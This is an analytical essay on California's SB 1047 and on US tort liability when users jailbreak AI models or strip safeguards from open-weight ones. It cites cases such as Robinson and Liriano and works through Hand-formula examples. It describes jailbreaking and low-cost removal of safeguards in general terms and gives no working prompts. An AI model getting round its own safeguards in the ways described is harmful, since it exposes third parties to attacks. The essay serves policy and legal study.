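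Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and offers it to the public from its own servers. In 2026, a user jailbreaks the model and uses its help to break into the controls of a water plant that serves a large city, causing $600 million of damage. The user has committed a crime, but to win a penalty from the developer, the state would have to prove the following.

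| Issue | April 8 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million |
| Danger from the model | It could make such an attack significantly easier | It could carry out such an attack or give precise instructions for one |
| Public information | Relevant to whether the model made the attack easier | Does not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find it elsewhere |
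| The developer's fault | An unreasonable risk at release, inadequate safeguards, or a failure to keep checking them | An unreasonable risk at release, or a failure to take reasonable care |
| Link to the damage | None needed for a fine | The violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

Under the April 8 draft, the state would first have to show that an attack on this scale would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. The developer could respond that textbooks, search engines and smaller models would have helped almost as much.

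The argument would then move to the safeguards. If the developer had made a positive safety determination because the model refused such requests, the state could call that determination unreasonable for ignoring the possibility that somebody would remove the refusals. Under the draft, a risk also counted as foreseeable once any developer of a comparable model had identified it. If the developer had made no determination, the state would argue that the safeguards were inadequate or that the developer had not done enough to stop users bypassing them, and the jailbreak would be strong evidence of this. The state would not have to prove that better safeguards would have saved the plant.

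Under the final text, much more would depend on what the model gave the user. If the model wrote the program that broke into the plant, the state could argue that it had provided precise instructions. The state would have a much weaker case if the model only explained how water plants control their pumps. The state could try the bill's general category of other harms of comparable severity, but a court might hesitate to let it avoid the specific rule for cyberattacks that way. The developer would also look for the same instructions on public websites.

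The state would then have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, or that the model posed an unreasonable risk when the developer released it. A developer that had tested its model against known jailbreaks, matched its competitors' safeguards and watched for abuse would have a good defense, even if the damage came to $600 million. A developer would not have a good defense if it had ignored a report of the same jailbreak a month earlier.

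Finally, the state would have to connect the violation to the damage, and the predictability of jailbreaks could help the developer here. If the developer had carelessly left out a classifier that this jailbreak would have beaten anyway, the omission would have made no difference. Ignoring the earlier report would be easier to connect to the attack, because a repair might have stopped it.

A developer could have been fined even if the damage was less than $500 million. The final text required only that the violation cause some injury or property damage, although *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes fines as depending on a critical harm. An attack that did $5 million of damage could have led to a fine if the developer had carelessly exposed the public to a much larger attack.

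If computing was the developer's only cost apart from labor, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $15 million under either version, which is 2.5 percent of the damage. A court could also award damages, which were the larger threat to the developer.

If the user had jailbroken a fine-tuned copy, the defendant could be the company that fine-tuned it. Under the final text, a security company that had spent $30 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the copy would be the developer, and the state would examine that company's safeguards instead. If the company had spent $1 million, the original developer would probably still have to defend the case, even if the security company had weakened the safeguards.

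## The argument that jailbreaks made the bill unworkable, and the replies (June to September 2024)

On June 21, 2024, the *Financial Times* quoted the hacker known as Pliny the Prompter, who regularly posts jailbreaks of leading models on social media. At the time, SB 1047 contained a test of whether a model had a "hazardous capability", and Pliny said all AI models "would fit that criteria".

Taken literally, this was wrong. The test was whether a model could make a catastrophe, such as a biological attack with mass casualties, significantly easier to cause. Pliny had shown only that people could get models to break their rules. Jailbreaking a model doesn't add to its knowledge, so one that lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon still can't help after a jailbreak. The models available to Pliny were also too small for the bill to cover, as Senator Wiener pointed out ten days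 later in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to two investment firms.

But Pliny was right about future models. If one had a hazardous capability, refusal training would not remove it, which is why the bill's drafters had told developers to judge a model as if its safeguards were gone.

Both sides largely accepted that models could be jailbroken, but they disagreed about what this meant for the bill. Opponents argued that no developer could comply with it, that compliance would not stop misuse anyway, and that the law should punish wrongdoers instead of regulating their tools. They often made all three arguments at once, although each needs different premises. Some supporters concluded from the same weakness that developers should not release dangerous models they could not secure.

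### The claim that nobody could comply

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this argument on June 5 in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He wrote that the bill might make developers liable if somebody used their models to do enormous damage, and that no developer could guarantee this would never happen. There was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Closed models were vulnerable too. Pliny kept jailbreaking them, and Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic had published an attack that worked on leading models and was hard to defend against.

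The industry group Chamber of Progress made a broader claim in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It said developers would have to imagine every harmful thing anyone might do with any app built on their model, which it called an "impossible task", and that they could face perjury charges if they failed.

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that every model can be jailbroken, which the research from 2023 supported. The second is that the bill required developers to guarantee that nobody would cause a catastrophe with their models. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, disputed the second in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Researchers at Caltech had called the necessary level of confidence "virtually impossible" to reach, and Brookings agreed. But the bill at the time required only "reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not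 mean certainty. By the time the bill passed, the standard was reasonable care, and a developer can take reasonable care and still have its model jailbroken.

Some opponents also left out the bill's alternatives to certification. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in June that developers would have to certify before training that their models would not enable hazardous capabilities. But under the bill, a developer that could not give this assurance could still train its model if it took other precautions.

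Ng had better grounds for his reading than his critics acknowledged. When he published his letter, the bill's duty to recheck safeguards still included the words "cannot remove or bypass", which legislators later dropped.

A successful jailbreak was not in itself a critical harm. If a user got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the explanation would still have to be correct, somebody would have to carry it out, many people would have to be hurt, and the model's help would have to have made a difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that a developer would not be liable for harm the attacker could have caused by other means, or for harm that did not result from the developer's own lack of care. A screenshot of a chatbot giving forbidden instructions would not have shown that the model contributed to a critical harm or that its developer had been careless.

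The argument over perjury was similar. Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, had claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who wrongly predicted that its safeguards would hold had committed no crime. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that he was broadly right about the law, but objected that company officers would have to swear to vague judgments about the size of various risks. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. This seems plausible, since readers couldn't tell from a list of fifty possible attacks which two worried the company. In August, legislators replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings doubted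 that this changed much, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them.

Wiener's letter also contained a mistake. He told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, until the August amendments the attorney general could sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. A founder who compared his assurance with the bill's text in July would have had reason to be suspicious.

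Ng made a different and stronger objection in a later letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He wrote that leading researchers disagreed about how to protect models from misuse, so a developer could not know which protections would count as appropriate under the law. It might adopt safeguards it honestly thought were reasonable, and years later a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were not. The change to reasonable care did not resolve this uncertainty, because a jury that has just heard how a jailbreak worked may well find it obvious that the developer should have blocked it.

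Among supporters, Mowshowitz noted that American law uses reasonable care as its default standard almost everywhere. He thought developers would like the alternatives less: strict liability, a government checklist or a panel of official experts. Wiener addressed the lack of settled standards in an August letter to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything. He also pointed to draft federal guidance on misuse and to the largest developers' existing promises to test their models for dangerous abilities.

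Anthropic provided the best evidence that a developer could comply. In July, it reported that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. In August, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said that the amended bill probably imposed a feasible burden and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic was not a typical developer, because it had proposed many of the amendments and already had a policy of the kind the bill required. But every covered developer would have been spending over $100 million to train a model or over $10 million to fine-tune one, so it could have afforded to write such a policy.

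The same letter partly supported Ng's complaint. Anthropic worried that outside auditors would have to judge, under ambiguous wording, whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It also thought the attorney general could overreach with the power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred. The bill therefore looks possible to comply with, though unclear in places.

According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a defense of the bill against criticism from House Democrats, the bill required only reasonable care in testing and precautions because developers could not foresee every harm. Jailbreaks are easier to foresee than most problems, because a developer knows they will happen even if it can't predict their wording. It can plan for its model's refusals to fail by adding other safeguards and deciding in advance who will fix newly discovered vulnerabilities. Pliny's repeated successes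 made it harder for a developer to defend having no such plan.

### Attacks the bill would not have stopped

Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gave an example in *The Orange County Register* that Chamber of Progress reproduced. A skilled hacker who writes poor English wants to break into a city's wastewater plant. He writes all the malicious code himself, then has a chatbot write a professional email that appears to come from the plant's IT director, so that he can steal a password. Ball asked how the model or its developer could identify the email's purpose. A security trainer might request the same email to teach staff what to watch for.

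The hacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because nothing in his request looks forbidden. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about phishing in March. Ball was right that a developer could follow every rule in the bill and still help with this attack.

He was less convincing when he suggested that the developer might then face an investigation for perjury, because failing to guess the purpose of an email is not lying. The bill probably would not have counted the model's contribution either. A hacker who can write the code for such an attack could get his English corrected in many other ways, and the final text required the model to carry out a cyberattack or give precise instructions for one, which polishing an email does not do. The bill would therefore not have punished the developer, though it would not have protected the plant.

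Whether the bill would have prevented other attacks is a separate question. Andreessen Horowitz said it would bring California essentially no benefit, partly because federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Ng also thought it would not make AI meaningfully safer. To show that the bill would do so little for safety, they would have had to show that safeguards do little even against the attacks in which the model's help matters most.

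Ball's example can't show this, because his hacker already has the code, which is the hard part. Someone who can't write the code has to ask for it, and a model or classifier is much more likely to recognize that request as dangerous. The attacker may still find a jailbreak, but the search takes time and gives the developer a chance to notice. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier.

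Anthropic believed that safety protocols like its own could greatly reduce misuse, but it was praising an approach it had already chosen, and its letter gave no figures. Andreessen Horowitz's estimate was much lower, and its letter gave no measurements either. The dispute depended on how much effort a safeguard adds for an attacker, which neither side tried to quantify.

### Regulating the tool or the wrongdoer

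Ng's main objection would have applied even if compliance were easy and effective. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he distinguished a technology, which people can use in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He thought regulators should focus on applications instead, by inspecting blenders and banning certain bombs.

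Ng compared AI models to motors, writing that nobody can build a motor that can't be used for harm, and nobody had found a way to make a model that people can't adapt to harmful ends. Jailbreaks supported the comparison. Ball likened the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill targeted AI technology when the law should penalize bad conduct.

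This argument assumes that the maker has little control over how people use its product, and that regulators can effectively regulate someone else instead. Both assumptions are reasonable for motors but doubtful for a model that its developer hosts. A motor manufacturer never learns what becomes of a motor it has sold, whereas the developer of a hosted model receives every request and can refuse it, block the customer or change the model overnight. Anthropic called AI systems more adaptable and programmable than most general-purpose technologies, and thought their developers could do a lot about misuse by others. Ng's comparison fits open-weight models much better, because they leave the developer's control once people download them.

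In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, attacked the other assumption. He asked whether, if al-Qaeda fine-tuned an open-weight model for terrorism, regulators would supervise al-Qaeda instead of the company that released the model. Regulating blenders works because a company sells them and an inspector can test one, but a terrorist with a jailbroken model has no product to inspect. Criminal law does apply, but it mostly takes effect after the attack, and it does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught or are willing to die. Ng's approach suits healthcare, his example of a risky application, where an identifiable business sells a product and wants to stay within the law.

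Regulators can sometimes act at points other than the AI model. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, agreed with him that companies offering biological manufacturing services needed tighter rules, but wanted controls on AI as well. Such rules would help whichever model an attacker used, and no jailbreak could get around them, but they would not help against an attack on a power grid.

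Ball's comparison with Ford also leaves out fault. To punish a developer under the bill, the state would have had to show that the developer had neglected its own duties, not merely that a criminal had used its model.

Wiener added that developers of any size could already be sued if their models contributed to harm, so rejecting the bill would not leave the user solely responsible. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. It also noted, correctly, that the bill created fines and shutdown orders that went well beyond ordinary lawsuits. The point about contracts is weaker in a jailbreak case, because the victim is usually someone who never agreed to the developer's terms.

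### Holding back models that cannot be secured

Opponents sometimes argued that the bill would end open releases because nobody could stop people from fine-tuning a model to do harm. Mowshowitz replied that if Meta could do nothing to stop people from using its Llama models to cause a catastrophe they could not cause any other way, then Meta had a real problem and should solve it before releasing the model. He gave the same advice to any developer that found it could not take reasonable care.

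Ng thought lawmakers should not demand what developers could not deliver, while Mowshowitz thought developers should not release models they could not make acceptably safe. Mowshowitz's conclusion follows only if the model gives an attacker something they can't get elsewhere and the possible harm outweighs the good the model would do. No model available in 2024 clearly met either condition, so his argument was about what developers should do later.

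A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's guide argued that if every model can be jailbroken, the bill would allow developers to release only models that weren't much good. Any capable programming model could help someone write a computer virus, and plenty of software is insecure enough for a virus to do $500 million of damage. The reader thought such models would do more good than harm, and that companies should fix their own software instead of suing the model's developer. The reader proposed exempting any help that a human expert could give, at least for cyberattacks. The bill's existing exemption covered only information that an ordinary person could find, and ordinary people can't write good viruses.

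This overstates how strict the bill was. It prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and Mowshowitz stressed that reasonable care involves weighing drawbacks against benefits. A developer could therefore have argued that its programming model was useful enough to justify some risk. But the reader had found a real difficulty, because the skills needed to repair software overlap heavily with those needed to attack it, and a developer can't withhold one without losing much of the other. The case for holding back a model is stronger when the danger is that it will help with pathogens, since few honest users need that help.

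The argument is also stronger for open-weight models. Brookings reported that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading ones in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A hosted model "cannot be secured" in the sense that some attackers will succeed some of the time, whereas anyone with a little skill will succeed against an open-weight model, and the developer can't respond. Brookings thought a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model under those conditions. It added that the bill would matter here only to the extent that existing tort law did not already require the same care.

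Ng was therefore right that the bill threatened some future open releases, although it did not ban them outright. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* defended the bill but also argued that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that prohibiting them would not keep bad actors from getting them. Mowshowitz replied to such worries that if the bill burdened open models more than others, it would be because open models were more dangerous.

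### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he doesn't mention jailbreaks or claim that no developer could comply.

Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could keep pace with the technology.

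Newsom's complaint about use resembles Ng's distinction between technologies and applications. His complaint about size, by contrast, implies that the law should cover more models. Alexander doubted that anyone held that view, because opponents had spent months demanding that smaller models be exempt. One of Alexander's sources read Newsom's message more generously, as a call to regulate applications. Alexander suspected that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies who opposed the bill, but his evidence was mainly their donations and connections.

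Earlier that month, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom had said the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry", as TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill* reported. He sounded more like the bill's opponents there than in his veto message, where he expressed the milder worry that the bill might curtail innovation.

Newsom also disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He believed developers had to adopt safety protocols and bad actors had to face severe, enforceable consequences. His call for more safeguards suggests that he did not think jailbreaks made them pointless.

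Ng nevertheless treated the veto as a win for his side. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he repeated that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate technology rather than applications. Ball was more conciliatory. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces to work on separately, such as audits of the most advanced models, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements. A developer could comply with any of these even if people regularly jailbroke its models.

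## How tort law treats harm done with a misused product (2024 and 2025)

Developers still faced legal risk after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongly harmed them, and it applies to every business that a legislature has not exempted. Ball, who had opposed the bill, argued in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this includes AI developers, since no law exempts software and Section 230, the statute that protects websites, covers only what their users post.

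Judges make most tort law, state by state, as they decide cases. When scholars began working out how it applied to advanced AI, they had almost no rulings on general-purpose models, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) acknowledged. Scholars therefore reasoned from cases about other dangerous products.

In 2024, the research organization RAND published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey. They concluded that developers already faced considerable liability, particularly if they skipped rigorous safety procedures. They were much less certain about liability for harm done by a third party who misuses a model, as in a jailbreak case.

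### What the victim has to prove

In the earlier example, a criminal jailbreaks a coding assistant and uses it to lock a hospital's files. To win a negligence suit against the model's developer, a victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused them damage.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses, so a patient who was injured because the hospital's systems were down would have a simpler claim than the hospital would if it lost only income.

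Judges can also rule that no duty exists in a whole category of cases because liability would harm ordinary commerce too much. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driver's licenses. Such a ruling ends the case before a jury considers how careful the defendant was.

Courts give a lot of weight to what other companies in the industry do when deciding whether a developer breached its duty. The RAND study recommends that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, monitor how customers use them, protect the models from theft and release them in ways that make their safeguards hard to remove. It also points out that careful companies can raise the industry's standard by publicizing their methods, since a court may later ask why a competitor didn't use them.

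To prove causation, the victim must link the harm to the developer's carelessness, not just to the model. If the developer left out a classifier, the hospital must connect that omission to the attack, which may be hard when nobody fully understands how the model works.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points to *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals case. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. The hospital could use this rule. The developer could still respond that the jailbreak would have beaten the classifier too. Experts could test that claim if the developer kept the attacker's prompts.

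Finally, a negligence claim requires actual damage, so a jailbreak that produces only a forbidden answer gives nobody a claim. If there is damage, the court awards enough to compensate for it, and may add punitive damages if the defendant was reckless.

### How much care is reasonable

A well-known test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, the comparison is between its burden and the expected harm it prevents.

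In this example with invented figures, a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

- Expected harm without the safeguard: 1% × $5 billion = $50 million a year
- Expected harm with it: 0.4% × $5 billion = $20 million a year
- Expected harm prevented: $30 million a year

The safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is careless even though attackers will sometimes get past it.

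The same test limits what a developer has to do. If a second safeguard would cost another $20 million and cut the chance of harm from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, it would prevent only $10 million of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. The test counts losses to honest users too. If the first safeguard blocked legitimate work worth $15 million a year, its full burden would be $35 million, and the developer could defend leaving it out.

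Real cases are much less precise. Under California's standard instruction, jurors simply decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. The parties would also dispute the probabilities. If the true chances were a tenth of those above, the safeguard would prevent only $3 million of expected harm, and no one has enough experience of such disasters to know which figures are right. Jurors who have just learned about a catastrophe may also overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

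### When a criminal's act frees the developer

Even a careless developer has another defense. It can argue that the criminal's decision to attack was a superseding cause, an act that comes between the carelessness and the harm and relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

According to the RAND study, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a third party's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the dangers that make the defendant's conduct careless, even if the act is a crime.

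If a landlord ignores a broken lock on the front door of an apartment building and an intruder walks in and attacks a tenant, it would make no sense to excuse the landlord because of the intruder. Ignoring the lock was careless because intruders might come in. A developer's safeguards are like the lock because they are meant to stop people from misusing the model. If the developer carelessly leaves one out, the misuse it would have prevented is a poor excuse.

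If a jailbreak was predictable, section 449 stops a careless developer from using the criminal's act as a defense. It doesn't make developers liable for every predictable jailbreak, because predictability doesn't prove carelessness. In the invented example, a developer that installed the first safeguard and skipped the second was not careless, so it would not need that defense.

A Florida case shows how far this kind of responsibility can extend. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to several people and killed a newspaper photo editor, Robert Stevens. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory, claiming that poor security had let the killer obtain the anthrax. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The closest parallel is a developer whose poor security lets somebody steal a dangerous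 model. The comparison with a public chatbot is weaker because millions of people use chatbots legitimately, while very few have a legitimate use for anthrax.

Some courts, by contrast, have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or too hard for courts to manage. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected states to disagree about AI liability as they had about gun liability. People harmed in similar ways by the same jailbreak could therefore get different outcomes in different states.

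Courts also disagree about how foreseeable a crime has to be. The RAND study notes that some courts hold a defendant liable only if the misuse was especially easy to foresee. In 2024, developers could still say that many of the harms they had warned about had never happened, but each incident weakens that response.

A developer might also argue that it could not have foreseen the particular wording that defeated its safeguards. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers a similar argument about autonomous agents and concludes that harm should not count as unforeseeable just because it came about in a novel way. The reasoning seems at least as strong for jailbreaks, since developers expect attackers to try new wordings.

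Ng argued that liability should attach to specific uses of AI rather than to the underlying technology. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, both as a reading of the law and as policy. But he doesn't say exactly how far their liability should go, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early so that developers don't withhold useful abilities.

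### Machines with their guards removed

For decades, courts have dealt with users who defeat safety devices, mostly after workplace accidents. Two New York cases are especially similar to the dispute over jailbreaks.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a manufacturer sold a plastic-molding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the mold. The buyer cut a hole in the gate because the gate made it difficult to mold beads onto a cord. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole and was caught in the mold. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that manufacturers are not liable when somebody substantially alters a product after it leaves their control and the alteration causes the injury. This applied even if the alteration was foreseeable, because manufacturers did not have to make safety features that nobody could get around.

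*Liriano v. Hobart* concerned Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old grocery store employee who lost a hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but somebody had removed the guard before the accident. The machine carried no warning against using it without the guard, although Hobart had learned that many customers removed theirs and had put warnings on later machines.

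New York's highest court decided in 1998 that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn of such a danger even if *Robinson* protected it from a claim about the machine's design. A warning costs much less than a tamperproof machine, and a manufacturer is well placed to learn how customers use its products. The following year, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that assigned 5 percent of the responsibility to Hobart and 95 percent to the store, after a reduction for Liriano's own share of the fault. Calabresi wrote that opinion too, and again let the jury infer causation from the kind of carelessness involved.

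*Robinson* is a poor fit for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, although its rejection of a duty to make safety features that nobody can defeat seems to favor AI developers. The manufacturer no longer controlled the molding machine when the buyer altered it by cutting the gate, but a developer still controls a hosted model, and a jailbreak does not alter the model. A jailbreaker is more like an operator who discovers that he can reach around the gate. The court would have to decide whether the gate was good enough, which is the ordinary question of reasonable care.

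The people defeating the safeguards also have different aims. The bead maker wanted to make beads, and its employee's injury was an accident, whereas the criminal who attacks the hospital intends the harm. That makes the criminal much more blameworthy, but it doesn't necessarily help the developer, because the safeguard was there to stop people with such intentions.

*Liriano* doesn't transfer directly either, because a warning not to bypass the safeguards wouldn't stop a criminal who wants to. But a developer that knows of a jailbreak it hasn't fixed could usefully warn deployers. The software firm that sells the coding assistant could then add its own filter or restrict the files the assistant can reach. The court's reasoning also applies more broadly. A hosted model's developer can learn about new jailbreaks from its own records and can often repair the safeguards itself, so a developer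 that knew about a jailbreak and did nothing would look worse than Hobart.

Liability can be divided, as the 5 percent figure shows, so a jury could put most of the blame on the criminal and a little on the developer. If the criminal has no money, how much the victim recovers may depend on the state. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share, while others can make one defendant pay everyone's share.

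Neither decision binds courts outside New York, and some other states let a jury decide whether a manufacturer should have foreseen the alteration.

### Open-weight models

*Robinson* is a much closer comparison for an open-weight model. A user who retrains the model to remove its refusals has altered it after it left the developer's control, just as the bead maker altered the gate. In New York, that alteration would probably be the developer's best defense.

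The victim could answer that the safeguards were never adequate. *Robinson* protects a manufacturer that sold a reasonably safe machine, and a model may not have been reasonably safe if anyone could remove its safeguards for a few dollars. The victim could also cite *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), in which the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard. There was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift to be used without the guard. Developers publish a model's parameters partly so that people can modify the model, although they may respond that their licenses forbid removing the safeguards.

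A negligence claim could avoid much of this argument by challenging the decision to release the model. If the release was careless because people were likely to strip the safeguards and cause a disaster, section 449 suggests that the developer should not be excused when someone does. The precaution to weigh under the Hand formula would then be keeping the model on the developer's own servers, since better refusal training would help little if users could remove it.

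The burden of that precaution includes the benefits the public would lose. Ramakrishnan notes that open models allow independent safety research and may reduce the power of a few large companies. Withholding a model also prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally capable one. An open model may help people defend their systems, but that benefit counts for much less when the danger is a pathogen.

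Even a victim with a good argument might be unable to prove which model the attacker used, because the developer has no record of what people do with their own copies. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may find that the choice itself was careless.

Victims may not be able to rely on product liability, the rules for defective products, some of which impose liability without fault. Courts have not settled whether a model is a product, though a federal trial court treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that releases a model without a commercial motive, but negligence law does.

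### Harm that nobody has to pay for

The developer in the Hand formula example could install the required safeguard and still leave the public with a 0.4 percent yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster. If the disaster happened, the victims would get nothing from the developer, because it had taken reasonable care. The public would therefore bear $20 million of expected harm a year.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. His *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) praised the bill's precautions but argued that they were not enough, because nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe. A victim can't easily prove that a developer neglected a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. Under strict liability, the developer would pay anyway, so it would have a reason to look for better safeguards than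 the industry's usual ones.

American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Such an activity must be uncommon and pose a large, foreseeable risk even when everyone is careful. Weil argued that training the most powerful models could meet both conditions.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. He argues that these account for most of the expected harm from AI, and that courts should use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk before one happens. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. If a court added $10 billion to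 the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would pay an average of $1 billion for the risk it took. Weil would also require developers of hazardous models to carry insurance, so that a cautious insurer would have a say in their decisions.

Van der Merwe and colleagues preferred regulation as the main tool, with tort law in support. They noted that victims may never learn that AI was involved, that cases can take years, and that the companies most willing to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. In August, Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he wrote that most of his critics doubted either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals could pass.

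Ramakrishnan, who worked on the RAND study and on the article with van der Merwe that drew a reply, accepts that the danger is serious but rejects strict liability. He gives the example of a model that teaches a beginner enough programming to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Weil's narrower rule covers harm from the inherent dangers of advanced AI, which makes it hard to apply to a jailbreak. Courts have generally refused to treat the sale of a dangerous object as abnormally dangerous when the harm comes from a buyer's misuse, and a developer would argue the same about its model.

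They also disagree about incentives. Weil argues that strict liability would not block worthwhile innovation, because a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable after its developer pays for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that developers don't collect all the benefits. If a security engineer uses a model to repair a hospital's software, patients benefit without paying the developer, but the developer would have to pay if a criminal misused the same ability. The developer might therefore block both uses. Weil has proposed subsidies for beneficial AI, but a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing a particular request. The objection is stronger for programming than for help with a pathogen, which few honest users need.

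Bankruptcy causes problems for both rules. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three sets of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's own expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
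| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The public would be far better off with the comprehensive precautions. But under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic ones, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Moving to the advanced set would cost it $40 million more but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because enough care can free it from liability. His figures only partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer could avoid $50 million of expected loss by spending an extra $40 million on them. But the comprehensive precautions cost $190 million more than the basic ones, so the developer would not buy them even to escape liability. The Hand formula would still require them,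 because they prevent much more harm than they cost.

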